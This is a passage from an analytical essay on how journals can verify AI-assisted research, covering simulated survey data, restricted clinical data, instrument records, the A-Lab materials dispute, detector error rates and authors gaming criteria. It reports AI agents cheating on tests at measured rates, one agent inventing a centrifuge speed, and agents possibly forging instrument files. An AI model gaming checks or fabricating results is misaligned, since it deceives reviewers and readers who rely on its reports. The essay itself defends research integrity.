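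When a model simulates the respondents, the first link in the provenance chain is the model itself. The author should therefore supply its exact version, the date, every prompt, the settings and all the raw answers, including those from discarded runs. Under disclosure rules such as GAMER, a guideline for reporting the use of generative AI in medical research, authors should state what they used AI for. The word "simulated" should also appear in the title or abstract and in every table, because someone who reads only a table headed "1,000 respondents" will miss a disclosure in the methods section and be misled.

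The evidence supports a claim about the model's answers, and simulating more people does not make it support a claim about the public. Suppose 62% of simulated voters support the tax, but only 55% of real voters do. Increasing the sample from 1,000 answers to 100,000 reduces the margin of error from about three points to 0.3, but the estimate will still be about seven points too high.

To draw conclusions about people, a researcher has to survey some of them. Suppose the researcher surveys 200 real voters and 56% support the tax, while the model predicts 61% for the same 200. The model overestimates support by five points, and subtracting those from its estimate for the whole group gives a corrected figure of 57%. Most of the uncertainty in that figure comes from the sample of 200 real voters, and the paper should report a margin of error that reflects this.

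Simulated answers can also closely match real ones because the model has memorized the real ones. *Large Language Models* (2024), a framework for economists, warns that a model prompted for hypotheses may reproduce ones from its training text. Similarly, a model simulating a famous experiment could reproduce the responses people gave in the original. As with benchmarks, a fair comparison needs data newer than the model.

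In a real survey, a paid participant can let a chatbot fill in the answers, and the author may honestly believe that 1,000 people took part. For an online survey, a journal could ask how the panel company recruited and identified its participants, and how many it excluded.

### Data that cannot be public

The usual objection to this is privacy, and it is a serious one for many datasets. Removing names is often not enough, since a rare disease, an age and a postcode may together identify a patient. Hashing the patient numbers doesn't help much either, because someone can hash every possible number and look for matches.

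But privacy more often stops data from being published than from being checked. Of the nine trials for which *Anaesthesia* received no patient-level data, only one involved a refusal on ethical grounds. An editor or an outside specialist can sign a confidentiality agreement and check the data without making them public.

Some authors offer an artificial dataset in place of the real one. *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets* attributes the appeal to the ethics approval, legal agreements and laborious preparation that real clinical data can require. An artificial copy lets a reader test whether the code runs, but it cannot confirm the published results. It also needs a permanent label so that later users don't mistake it for real patient data.

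For the results themselves, a trusted third party can run the author's code where the data already are. Researchers using OpenSAFELY, which holds health records from England's National Health Service, write their code on dummy data. The platform then runs the code on the real records and keeps a public log of what it ran. In France, the certification agency cascad reruns the analyses in economics papers that use confidential data and issues a certificate if the results match.

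| What the journal needs to know | If the data are public | If the data are restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | The checker downloads it | The data holder confirms it to the editor |
| Did the author use that file? | The checker compares the hashes | The data holder compares the hashes |
| Do the rows describe real people? | The provider documents how it collected them | An inspector compares a random sample with the original records |
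| Does the code give the printed numbers? | Anyone can rerun it | An approved checker reruns it inside the secure system |
| Did the author report every analysis? | The author supplies a dated plan and a full log | The secure system supplies its own log |

The log in the last row can make restricted data better evidence than public data, because a secure system records every query and an author cannot try fifty analyses in private first. However, the data holder may not be independent. A drug company that runs its own secure system has an interest in its trial's outcome, so the journal should choose the inspector, and the paper should name the inspector and list which of the five questions that person answered.

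## Laboratory science: instrument records, identification of the product and independent repetition

A chemical reaction leaves much less to check than a clinical trial, after which an inspector can go back to the hospital's records. No program can rerun the reaction, so a reader who doubts the paper has to rely on the instrument files, examine what remains of the sample, or repeat the experiment. The methods section is weak evidence because an AI agent can invent parts of it, as Kimi did when it made up a centrifuge speed for copper nanomaterials.

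A journal can ask for five kinds of evidence. The costs in the table are rough estimates for ordinary chemistry and biology.

| Evidence | What the author supplies | Cost | False claim it would stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw instrument files | The unedited files, with the instrument's settings | Minutes per file, plus storage | A graph of a measurement that never took place |
| Calibration and controls | Measurements of a known standard, and runs that rule out other causes | A few extra runs | An impurity or a misaligned instrument mistaken for an effect |
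| Identification | Measurements that distinguish the product from the likely alternatives | Hours or days of a specialist's time | One substance reported as another |
| Search for earlier work | The closest known result and how the new one differs | A few hours | A rediscovery reported as a discovery |
| Repetition by another laboratory | The full procedure and any special materials | Days to years | A fluke, or an effect that depends on something unrecorded in one laboratory |

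### Raw files, calibration and controls

When a chemist measures a sample, the instrument saves a file that usually includes the date and settings. Somebody then subtracts the background, and perhaps smooths the curve, to produce the graph in the paper. The file is harder to fake than the graph, but an agent that can program may be able to do it. Like execution logs, instrument files are much better evidence if the instrument's computer sends them straight to an archive that neither the author nor the agent can edit.

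Reading raw instrument files takes special software and skill, so reviewers have had good reason not to want them, but AI is making this easier. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, Claude analysed a contract laboratory's raw files from two instruments commonly used to identify molecules. It took 23 minutes for one instrument's files and 19 for the other's, and its results matched the laboratory's own. Anthropic was testing its own model, but the result suggests that a journal could have such files read routinely.

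Detectors at the biggest research facilities produce too much raw data to keep, so software has to filter it before storage, and nobody can re-examine what it discards. Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science*, a July roadmap for autonomous laboratories, want the record to state what was removed and why, which is a sensible minimum.

A genuine instrument file can still contain a measurement error. If a powder sits slightly too high in an X-ray instrument, every peak in the measurement shifts, and a chemist may think the crystal has changed. Mixing in a little silicon, whose peaks have known positions, reveals the error.

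Controls catch a different kind of mistake, in which the result is real but the explanation is wrong. In 2003 Nicholas Leadbeater and Maria Marco reported that the Suzuki coupling, a common way to join two carbon-based molecules, could work without its usual palladium catalyst. Two years later Leadbeater's group found that the sodium carbonate in the flask had contained about 50 parts per billion of palladium, which was enough to catalyze the reaction. The product and the files were genuine, but palladium had been present all along. Repeating the reaction with sodium carbonate from several suppliers might have exposed the problem in a few days. A second laboratory that used the same supplier could have confirmed the false explanation.

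### Automatic checks in crystallography

Crystallographers have the most experience of checking results with software. They work out where the atoms in a crystal are from the way it scatters X-rays, and report the result in a standard text format, the Crystallographic Information File (CIF), so one program can check every paper.

That program is checkCIF, a free service of the International Union of Crystallography. It takes minutes and asks questions such as these:

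- Does the chemical formula agree with the list of atoms?
- Did the measurement cover enough of the crystal's possible reflections?
- Are any atoms too close together, or any bonds an implausible length?
- Has the author overlooked a symmetry in the structure?
- Do the data show electrons where the model has no atom?

Each failed test produces an alert. Level A means a probable serious problem, B a potentially serious one, and C something to check. G alerts give general information. The Union's journals expect authors to fix the cause of a level A alert or explain it in the file, where reviewers and readers can see the explanation. An unusual but genuine structure can also set off an alert, so an alert doesn't mean automatic rejection. Other fields could copy this arrangement.

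The Protein Data Bank, the public archive for structures of proteins and other large biological molecules, produces a validation report for each entry. Some tests check for overlapping atoms or protein chains bent at unlikely angles, and others compare the model with the measurements. Crystallographers usually set aside 5% to 10% of the reflections, fit the model to the rest, and check how well it predicts the ones they set aside, much as machine learning researchers use a test set. The report also ranks the structure against the whole archive and against structures measured at a similar level of detail. A poor ranking does not keep a structure out of the archive, but many journals ask for the report so that reviewers can judge the structure.

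Fabricated structures have passed such checks. In January 2010 the journal *Acta Crystallographica Section E* announced that it was retracting at least 70 structures from two groups at Jinggangshan University in China. The groups had reused genuine measurements of one compound to report other compounds, changing an atom or two each time, for instance by replacing one metal with another.

A substituted atom has the wrong number of electrons. The model can fit the data only if that atom vibrates much more or much less than its neighbours, which a test comparing the motion of bonded atoms can detect. Comparing the data files of different papers also revealed the reuse, which software could not have detected by examining one paper at a time.

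In 2006 a paper in *Nature* reported the structure of C3b, an immune protein. Bert Janssen and colleagues objected in 2007 that the molecules formed layers that did not touch, so the crystal could not have held together. The data also showed no sign of the water that fills the gaps in real protein crystals. They could check this because the Protein Data Bank had the processed measurements, although it did not require all researchers to submit them until 2008. The University of Alabama at Birmingham concluded in 2009 that this structure and about ten others were probably fabricated, but the Office of Research Integrity announced its own finding only in 2018.

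Both cases led crystallographers to take the underlying data more seriously. But the checks still test whether a structure is plausible and fits the data, and a wrong structure can pass them. Writing about a robotic laboratory in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) quote a warning that a good fit and a successful checkCIF test do "not justify the attribute 'correct structure'".

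### What A-Lab made

A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic powders. Software selects a recipe, robots mix and heat the ingredients, and an X-ray instrument measures the product for eight minutes. Other software then infers what the powder contains and, if the target is missing, selects what to try next. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, November 2023) reported that A-Lab had made 41 novel compounds from 58 targets in 17 days.

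Within days, Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, raised objections on social media. He then re-examined the results with Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and others, and their analysis became the paper by Leeman and colleagues.

One example is Mg₃NiO₄, a disputed product that people had helped make by regrinding and reheating the powder. The target was an ordered crystal, in which magnesium and nickel atoms each have fixed places. But chemists have long known that magnesium oxide and nickel oxide also mix in almost any proportion, with the two metals scattered at random over the same places. To claim a new material, A-Lab's team had to show that the metals were ordered.

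X-rays can settle this. A crystal reflects them strongly only at certain angles, which depend on the distance d between its layers of atoms and the wavelength λ:

λ = 2d sin θ

The ordered crystal repeats every 4.20 ångströms (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), and a standard X-ray source has a wavelength of 1.54 ångströms. By Bragg's law, sin θ = 0.183, so the X-rays reflect at an angle θ of 10.6°. The usual graph plots twice this angle, so the peak appears at 21.1°. In the random mixture, reflections from the layers halfway between cancel this peak, and A-Lab's measurement had no peak there.

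The spacing also matched the random mixture. Pure magnesium oxide repeats every 4.214 ångströms and pure nickel oxide every 4.172. A-Lab's powder, at 4.203, was about a quarter of the way from the first to the second, as expected for a random mixture of three parts magnesium to one part nickel. The robots had made a powder with the right composition, but it was a well-known kind of material.

Leeman and colleagues found at least one fault in the analysis of 35 of the 36 products that A-Lab's team had classed as full successes:

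| Fault | Products affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The proposed structure fits the data very poorly, often missing strong peaks | 18 |
| The team fitted a different structure from the one it had predicted | 8 |
| Nothing shows the ordering that would distinguish the product from a known compound | 24 |
| The compound was already in the main database of inorganic crystals | 3 |

A reanalysis of A-Lab's results concluded that it had discovered no new materials. Five of the products were close relatives of Naples yellow, a pigment that the ancient Egyptians used. One of those five was supposed to contain tin and antimony atoms in an ordered arrangement. Tin has 50 electrons and antimony has 51, so X-rays can barely distinguish them. Neither a person nor a better AI system could have established the ordering from the X-ray data without another kind of measurement.

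The critics' own analysis was limited because they had only the published graphs, not the original measurements. Their software could not read the green dots that marked the data, so they reconstructed the points by adding the fitted curve to the plotted errors. They do not claim that their fits are definitive. The raw files would have made this reconstruction unnecessary and the argument about fit quality easier to settle. Their strongest objections, about missing peaks and compounds already in the database, do not depend on fine details of the fit.

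Gerbrand Ceder, one of A-Lab's leaders, replied in December 2023 with more data that he argued confirmed A-Lab had made the compounds. According to Chemistry World (2024), he agreed that a human could analyse the samples better, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. This is a fair defence of the experiment, but it doesn't support the claim that the compounds were new, which depends on what the samples contained.

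*Nature* published a correction in 2026. In it, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, in *Author Correction*, say that "novel" was meant to describe materials new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. After reanalysing the other 40 reported successes by hand, they confirmed 36 and called four inconclusive. Reviewers checked the reanalysis. The corrected paper therefore reports 36 successes from 57 targets, or 63%. (These are not the same 36 products that the critics examined.)

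The two sides now disagree less than they seem to. The corrected paper counts a target as made if the powder contains either the ordered compound or a partly disordered version with the same overall composition and crystal structure. By that rule, A-Lab can succeed by making a material chemists already knew. The paper also reports that many samples contained prominent by-products. The work is still a good result about automation, but its chemistry result is much weaker than the original paper claimed.

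A proper search for earlier work would have supported the weaker claim from the start. The team's search excluded compositions that appeared in a handbook or in a dataset drawn from more than 24,000 publications. But the team took its targets from a database that lists only ordered structures, so a known random mixture did not count as a match. A better rule would require authors to name the known material closest to each new one and the measurement that distinguishes the two. They should also repeat the search just before publication, since other chemists had reported three of the compounds after the list of known materials was compiled.

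A specialist's check need not take long. If the critics are right that 24 of the 36 products lacked evidence of ordering, a specialist who examined three at random would have had a 97% chance of finding at least one of the 24. The software may also have improved. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues describe a newer agent for this kind of X-ray analysis that flags cases it cannot handle instead of forcing a fit.

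Corrections spread slowly. A review from February 2026, *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery*, still credits A-Lab with 41 new compounds, nearly two years after the critique appeared.

### Three claims about one enzyme system

Novelty is also disputed in a recent biology case. On September 23, 2026, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced a discovery made "with only high-level direction from our scientists". About 950 Claude agents had spent 21 hours searching DNA databases. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) explains that the agents collected more than 200,000 reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. They picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote reports on 20.

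One of those systems occurs in viruses that infect bacteria. It combines a previously identified reverse transcriptase, a neighbouring gene, and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The repeats resemble part of CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists adapted for editing genes. The announcement implies three claims that each need separate evidence: that the pattern exists, that it does something, and that nobody had noticed it before.

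The claim that the pattern exists is the easiest to check. If the authors list the database entries, anyone can download the sequences and look for the repeats. A journal could also ask them to sequence one of the viruses again, because software that pieces DNA together from short fragments often makes mistakes with repeats.

Anthropic's scientists found that when one of the viruses infected *Staphylococcus* bacteria, the repeats were copied into distinct short RNA molecules. Recul concludes from this that the repeats have a function. That goes a little too far, because living things copy plenty of DNA into RNA for no known purpose. A stronger test would be to disable the enzyme or delete the repeats, see whether the infection changes, and then restore them to see whether the change disappears. This could take weeks or months.

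Bassi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* that Anthropic's experts do not know what the system does. The term "CRISPR-like" is therefore justified as a description of how the repeats are arranged, but there is no evidence that the system can edit genes.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disputes the claim that nobody had noticed Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery before. He had kept dissertation drafts and unpublished analyses of these systems in a private Claude account, and he told CNN that Anthropic's result was "essentially the same finding" (Hunt, 2026, *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*). Mestre does not accuse the company of deliberately taking his work. He thinks it more likely that people guided the search more than Anthropic has suggested.

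Anthropic told *The New York Times* that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team could not see them. The newspaper's September story also appeared in The Irish Times as *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

Both accounts could be true, because two groups can find the same thing independently. Something similar happened to José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London. According to Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), his team had spent most of a decade working out how some superbugs spread antibiotic resistance. When he described the problem to Co-Scientist, its top hypothesis was the team's unpublished answer. Penadés asked Google whether it had had access to his computer, and Google said it had not.

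A literature search cannot find unpublished work, so it can support at most a statement such as "we found no published description of this system before September 2026". Mestre's account does not contradict that statement. Recul reports that Anthropic says Claude "appears" to be the first to notice the combination. This is more careful than "novel" in the headline, but it still goes beyond what a search can show.

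Settling who was first would require Mestre's dated drafts, and settling how much the machine did would require the agents' prompts and full logs. An outside biologist could examine both sets of records in confidence, and would need to compare the particular viruses and genes as well as the general idea. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin points out that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Anthropic therefore had plenty of expertise available, but only the logs can show how much of it went into the search.

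### Whether robots can make repetition affordable

Repeating an experiment can be very slow. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 prominent papers. By 2021, after eight years, Timothy Errington and colleagues had completed 50 experiments from 23 papers. The published papers did not contain enough detail to plan a repeat of any of the 193 experiments. A journal that wants repeatable work should therefore ask for the full procedure, even if it does not plan to have the experiments repeated.

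Some journals repeat experiments. *Organic Syntheses*, founded in 1921, publishes a procedure only after it has worked in the laboratory of one of the journal's editors. The journal can do this because it publishes few procedures and most take only days.

Robots could make repetition possible on a larger scale. A-Lab ran 353 experiments in 17 days, or about 21 a day. At that speed, it could have repeated all 36 confirmed successes in about two days. A similar laboratory used only for checking could test roughly 2,500 materials a year, three times each.

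That estimate applies only to a narrow kind of chemistry. A-Lab works with powders that are stable in air, its team excluded toxic and very rare elements, and people still have to refill the ingredients and clean the sample holders. Repetition would also have missed A-Lab's main errors, because the same recipe would have produced the same powder and the same software would have misidentified it again.

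For this reason, the most useful proposal from Ferreira da Silva and colleagues may be to check an agent's important decisions against measurements that the agent does not control. They also want each automated run to record the plan, the data, the AI model versions, and any human approvals. Their two-year roadmap includes a benchmark, due in the first year, for how reproducible and efficient automated laboratories are. They suggest reporting the energy used per validated experiment and the extra work that verification adds. Journals need figures like these to decide where requiring repetition is practical.

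The roadmap also describes cloud laboratories, where robots and technicians carry out experiments that customers submit as code. If authors supplied their procedures as code, a journal could order a repeat almost as easily as it reruns a script. The journal should choose a different facility from the author's, with chemicals from different suppliers, because otherwise a hidden impurity like the palladium might be present in the repeat too.

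Google DeepMind interviewed ten of its researchers and engineers for *Conjecture Machines*, which argues that AI agents have made ideas easy to generate, while testing them remains slow and costly. It proposes that public research bodies rent out bench space and instrument time, and that governments build shared automated laboratories that outside scientists can apply to use. The US National Science Foundation has already committed $100 million to a network of such facilities. But Google DeepMind warns that automated laboratories suit only some fields, are expensive to build, and cannot make cells grow faster. The company is investing in these laboratories itself, so it has little reason to exaggerate their limits.

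Journals could soon reasonably require repetition of the main result in a paper on oven-made powders, or on any other short, standard procedure that robots already perform. In most of biology, repetition will remain too slow to require routinely. Biology journals could require it only for results that other people will quickly rely on, such as the basis for a clinical trial, and otherwise limit the claim to what one laboratory observed.

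A cheaper option is to post the sample to another laboratory. A-Lab makes several grams of each powder, and another laboratory could have measured one gram in an afternoon with different instruments and its own software. This could have settled much of the argument about what A-Lab had made, though it would not have shown that the recipe works every time. Biologists can do the same with a virus or a cell line. A journal could require authors to keep part of every important sample for several years and send some to a checker on request, with exceptions for material that is dangerous or decays.

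## How the requirements themselves go wrong

An evidence requirement can go wrong by passing unsound work (a false acceptance) or failing sound work (a false rejection). Careless checking causes some of these errors, but many come from the requirement itself. One reason is that the specialists who write it know their field so well that they no longer notice some of its rules.

### Rules that nobody wrote down

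Every field has unwritten rules about units, significance thresholds, sampling and acceptable changes to the data, and a checker that omits them can mark a right answer wrong. *Self-verifiable LLM-driven science and why it needs human researchers* (Medvedev, Krivoshchapov and Ostarkov, 2026) illustrates this with weightlifting. If a lifter loads 40 kilograms onto each end of a bar that weighs 20, as many do, the total is 100 kilograms, but a checker that counts only the plates will expect 80.

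The three chemists had AI agents write scientific arguments as Lean proofs. The conclusion has to follow from what is on the page, so an agent must state the assumptions it relies on. Lean checks the reasoning, and a person reads only the assumptions and the conclusion, and approves them or sends them back. Two agents, running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, each attempted four tasks:

- **Balls:** Ten balls drawn from a box of 50 were all black. In similar boxes, the black share averages 75%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. What is the chance that the next ball is black?
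- **Fish:** Which species live in an unstudied Finnish lake, and how many fish are there? The agents could request observations, and a simple simulation supplied the results.
- **Salt:** When should a cook add salt to a litre of heating water so that it boils soonest?
- **Coffee:** How long does a cup of coffee take to cool from 90 °C to 60 °C? The agents could choose the cup.

| Task and agent | Lines of proof | Lines a person read | Rounds of human review | Answer |
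|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balls, Claude | 363 | 23 | 2 | 81.5% |
| Balls, GPT | 289 | 24 | 2 | 81.5% |
| Fish, Claude | 428 | 97 | 6 | About 5,875 fish |
| Fish, GPT | 207 | 39 | 2 | About 3,388 fish |
| Salt, Claude | 329 | 41 | 5 | Adding it at once is no slower |
| Salt, GPT | 273 | 27 | 5 | Adding it at once is no slower |
| Coffee, Claude | 115 | 25 | 1 | About 22 minutes |
| Coffee, GPT | 273 | 16 | 4 | 30 to 32 minutes |

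The person had to read at most 97 lines, while the longest proof was 428 lines long. This saves work, but less than it appears to, because only one of the eight proofs passed human review in a single round.

The coffee answers differ because the assumptions do. Claude's agent chose a 250-millilitre cup with a radius of 4 centimetres in a room at 20 °C, and assumed that each square metre of surface loses 25 watts for every degree above room temperature. The cooling time is then

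t = (C/G) × ln(70/40)

where C is the heat the coffee gives up per degree of cooling (about 1,050 joules) and G is the cup's heat loss per second for each degree above room temperature (about 0.44 watts). The result is about 1,340 seconds, or 22 minutes. If the assumed 25 watts became 15, the same formula would give 37 minutes, and Lean would accept the proof just as readily. A person with a thermometer could discover which figure suits a real cup.

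The two agents' agreement about the balls also depends on a shared assumption that the number of black balls varies from box to box according to a smooth curve called a beta-binomial distribution. This is a conventional choice, but the task gave only the average and the standard deviation, and other distributions fit both. Whoever approves the line about the distribution therefore affects the answer. Suppose that about 14% of the boxes are entirely black and the rest hold 35 or 36 black balls. Ten black balls in a row would then make an all-black box very likely, and the chance that the next ball is black would be 96%, compared with 82% under the beta-binomial.

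This is a general problem with proving scientific claims. A proof goes from assumptions to their consequences, but scientists usually have to go from observations back to a theory that could explain them. Seeing ten black balls implies nothing about the eleventh without an assumption about how the boxes were filled. Medvedev and colleagues point out that more data cannot remove the need for such an assumption, although it often makes the exact choice matter less.

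The tasks are too simple to show that the method would work on real research. Each has a fairly standard model that a scientist can judge without much trouble, whereas a paper in cell biology might need hundreds of assumptions, some disputed. The experiment also did not measure how often a reviewer approves a bad assumption, which is the error that matters most here. Medvedev and colleagues count all eight answers as correct, but if both agents were studying the same simulated lake, at least one of the two fish estimates was well off. Claude's own estimate ranged from about 2,800 to 17,000, depending on how easy it assumed the fish were to detect.

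Reading the assumptions is much like checking statement fidelity in mathematics, except that no library of agreed definitions exists for lakes and coffee cups. Medvedev and colleagues suggest building databases of assumptions that experts have certified. A journal can start more simply by giving a draft criterion and the same ten papers to two specialists and one capable outsider, who work separately. If the specialists agree with each other but not with the outsider, they are probably using a rule that the draft leaves out, and somebody should write it down. If the specialists disagree, better wording may not help.

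### Criteria that the field disputes

In 1985 the sociologist Harry Collins described the hardest kind of disagreement, which he called the experimenter's regress. Scientists trust a result if it came from a good apparatus. But the obvious way to tell whether a new kind of apparatus is good is to check whether it gives the right result, and nobody yet knows what the right result is.

Collins's main example is the search for gravitational waves, tiny ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. Around 1970 the physicist Joseph Weber reported detecting them, but six other experiments found nothing. Either Weber was wrong or the other detectors were not good enough. Collins argued that no formal criterion could decide between these explanations, and that physicists settled the matter by negotiation, in which careers and other interests played a part.

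The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) replies that the physicists had good reasons to side against Weber. The critics had sent pulses of known energy into their detectors and picked them up, while Weber's method failed to detect such pulses. They had exchanged data and programs, and had tried Weber's preferred analysis on their own data without finding a signal. Weber had also admitted a programming error that produced false detections, and had reported matching signals from two detectors in data recorded four hours apart.

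Collins objected that an artificial pulse is only a substitute for a real wave, so a detector that registers the pulse might still miss the wave. He was right, but there is serious reason to doubt a method that misses even the artificial pulse. The encyclopedia's account of Weber is more convincing than Collins's. It also includes the concession that the physicists judged well without applying a formal rule, which is important to anyone writing a requirement. Nobody in 1969 could have specified how many programming errors would discredit a result.

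Data & Society's *Response to the American Science Acceleration Project (ASAP) Request for Information* (2025) applies the regress to AI. The research institute imagines a model that finds early signs of disease in scans that doctors had judged clear. The doctors can't confirm the finding by looking again, because they have already missed it. The institute concludes that the only way out is trusted social mechanisms, such as peer review, reproducibility and shared standards. It cites the 1976 proof that four colours are enough for any map, which relied on a computer to check more cases than people could check by hand. Mathematicians came to trust the proof partly because other teams rewrote the programs and ran them on different machines.

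"Only" is too strong, because the doctors could follow the patients for two years and see who becomes ill, which would test the model against something other than opinion. In 2005 a proof assistant checked the whole four-colour proof, so accepting the proof no longer requires trusting the original programs. AI-generated papers have also already got past peer review. But Data & Society is right that somebody has to decide what counts as a test, and in a new subject the people qualified to decide may not agree.

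A journal can handle such a dispute without picking a winner in a few ways. Before the experiment, it can ask each side to write down what result would change its mind, and publish both answers. It can also have an outsider add an artificial signal to some of the data without telling the team which part. Physicists searching for gravitational waves later did this, and they detected real ones in 2015 with far more sensitive instruments. If the two sides still want different criteria, the paper can report whether the result meets each one and state which criterion supports the claim it is allowed to make.

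### Small error rates and thousands of papers

Even a criterion that everyone accepts can flag more honest authors than dishonest ones. Suppose a publisher receives 10,000 papers, of which 200 (2%) are fabricated. An automatic check that catches 90% of the fabricated papers and wrongly flags 5% of the others will flag 180 fabricated papers and 490 genuine ones. Only 27% of the flagged papers are fabricated.

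If p is the share of papers that are fabricated, c the share of those that the check catches and f the share of sound papers it wrongly flags, then

share of flags that are correct = pc ÷ (pc + (1 − p)f)

The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on p, the share of papers that are fabricated. 82% of the flags would be correct if 20% of the papers were fabricated, but only 3.5% if 0.2% were. A tool's published precision may therefore not hold elsewhere. FabScore's 98.6%, for example, came from AI-generated papers in which fabrication was common, so a journal that receives mostly sound papers should expect lower precision.

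A second check with the same error rates can help a great deal, depending on how the publisher combines the two:

| Rule for flagging a paper | Fabricated papers flagged, out of 200 | Sound papers flagged, out of 9,800 | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first check flags it | 180 | 490 | 27% |
| Both checks flag it | 162 | About 25 | 87% |
| Either check flags it | 198 | About 956 | 17% |
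| Both flag it, but the second repeats half of the first's false alarms | 162 | 245 | 40% |

Requiring both checks to agree nearly eliminates the false alarms, but 38 fabricated papers get through instead of 20. The publisher also saves work, because it runs the second check only on the 670 papers that the first one flagged.

The last row shows why the second check must be independent, meaning that its mistakes are unrelated to the first one's. Two AI reviewers that read the same manuscript are unlikely to be independent, because both may wrongly flag the same odd but genuine table. A check that uses different evidence is more likely to be independent. If the first program looks for suspicious patterns in the numbers, the second check could be a call to the hospital that holds the records.

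A stricter cut-off is another option. Suppose it catches only 70% of the fabricated papers but wrongly flags just 1% of the sound ones. The check then flags 238 papers, 59% of which are fabricated, and misses 60 other fabrications. That would be reasonable for routine screening but not for trials that doctors are about to act on, where a missed fabrication can injure patients and a false alarm usually takes up some of the author's time.

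High-energy physicists had to raise their threshold for evidence in the 1960s. They looked for new particles as bumps on a graph, and informally accepted a bump three standard deviations above the background. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, chance alone produces a bump that large in 0.27% of the places they looked. They were drawing so many graphs each year that some false bumps were almost certain, so they raised the threshold to four standard deviations, which cut the rate to 0.0064%. In 10,000 places, chance would then produce fewer than one false bump on average, instead of 27. AI agents can now run many more analyses than the number of graphs those physicists drew, so a threshold that worked when each analysis took a month may need to rise for the same reason.

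A false alarm also does less damage if the flag is only a request for the original file, since an honest author who kept the file can clear it up the same day. If the flag means "suspected fraud", the publisher in the example has wronged 490 authors.

### When authors write to the test

Once authors know a criterion, they can aim for it, as schools judged on test scores teach to the test. If a journal rewards complete logs, some authors will submit complete logs with little research behind them. AI agents can do this without being told to cheat. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* recorded cheating in 0.8% of runs by GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0% of runs by Gemini 4 Neon. InternetUA's Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives rates of 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash on the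 same test in December 2026.

Percentage thresholds are easy to exploit. Suppose a journal accepts a paper if 95% of its numbers link to an output file. An author with one invented headline result can add a table of 40 trivial numbers, all linked, and pass. A better rule would require a link for every number in the abstract and conclusions, regardless of how many numbers in the appendix are linked.

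Unlimited attempts cause a worse problem. Suppose a publisher's checking program passes 10% of fabricated papers, and an agent can run it privately as many times as needed before submitting. If the agent writes 20 versions and each has an independent 10% chance of passing, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The real figure would be lower if the versions resembled each other, but higher if the agent learned from each failure. The publisher would still think its program caught 90% of fabricated papers.

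Keeping the program secret would prevent this, but honest authors benefit from running it because they can correct their mistakes before submission. The journal can publish the rules and the program but keep secret what it will inspect. For instance, authors would know that an inspector may ask for the original records of any ten patients, but not which ten. Gray Swan similarly keeps its test questions private so that they stay out of models' training data. A journal should also change its hidden checks from time to time, since authors tell each other what was inspected.

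Gaming a requirement does little harm when the easiest way to meet it is to do the research. For example, it is hard to send another laboratory a gram of the powder a paper describes without having made the powder. Instrument files offer less protection now that AI agents may be able to forge them. A journal choosing between two kinds of evidence should therefore ask which would be harder to fake with current AI models.

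Criteria also change how honest authors work, sometimes for the worse. The philosopher of science Sabina Leonelli (2018) warns in *Re-Thinking Reproducibility as a Criterion for Research Quality* that pressure to be reproducible can lead researchers to write general procedures and leave out the peculiarities of their own laboratory. Mice, for example, react to small changes in food, bedding and light, but papers seldom report these details. Another laboratory might need them to understand why its mice behaved differently.

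### Research that nobody can repeat

Leonelli's larger argument is that reproducibility is not a single standard. The word means something different in each of six kinds of research:

| Kind of research | Example | What "reproducible" means |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Computer engineering | The same data give the same results |
| Tightly controlled experiments | Clinical trials | Another run of the experiment gives the same results |
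| Partly controlled experiments | Psychology, work on laboratory animals | Different experiments agree, or their differences reveal something important |
| Work on rare or unique material | Archaeology, history | Any skilled researcher with the same material would get similar results |
| Case description | Medical case reports | Any skilled observer would notice similar patterns |
| Participant observation | Anthropology | It does not apply, because researchers expect observers to differ |

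A criterion that suits disciplines at the top of the table can do harm in those further down. If two laboratories get different results from the same experiment on mice, a pass-or-fail replication rule would reject the first paper, even though the difference may come from the lighting, which would be useful to discover. Two anthropologists who each live in the same village for a year will see different things, however careful they are.

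Collins described the regress, but unlike Leonelli he thinks scientists should keep aiming for replication, even though they often fall short. Leonelli replies that this still treats replication as the mark of good science. She quotes the philosopher John Norton, who points out that a result can remain credible after a failed replication, or incredible after a successful one. Norton's chapter *Replicability of Experiment* compares the appeal of replication to an audience shouting "Do it again!" at a conjurer. But a good conjurer can repeat a trick, so repeating a result doesn't by itself show that it is real.

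Leonelli is right about the variety, but AI has since weakened one part of the 2018 argument. For archaeology and case reports, the argument assumes that any skilled person in the same place would have seen much the same thing. Readers can't test this, so they have to trust that a skilled person was there. A language model can write a convincing account of an excavation that nobody carried out.

Every field can require traceable sources, even where repetition makes no sense, though what counts as a source depends on the field. Leonelli recommends something similar, because researchers who cannot rely on repetition tend to document more carefully how they produced their data.

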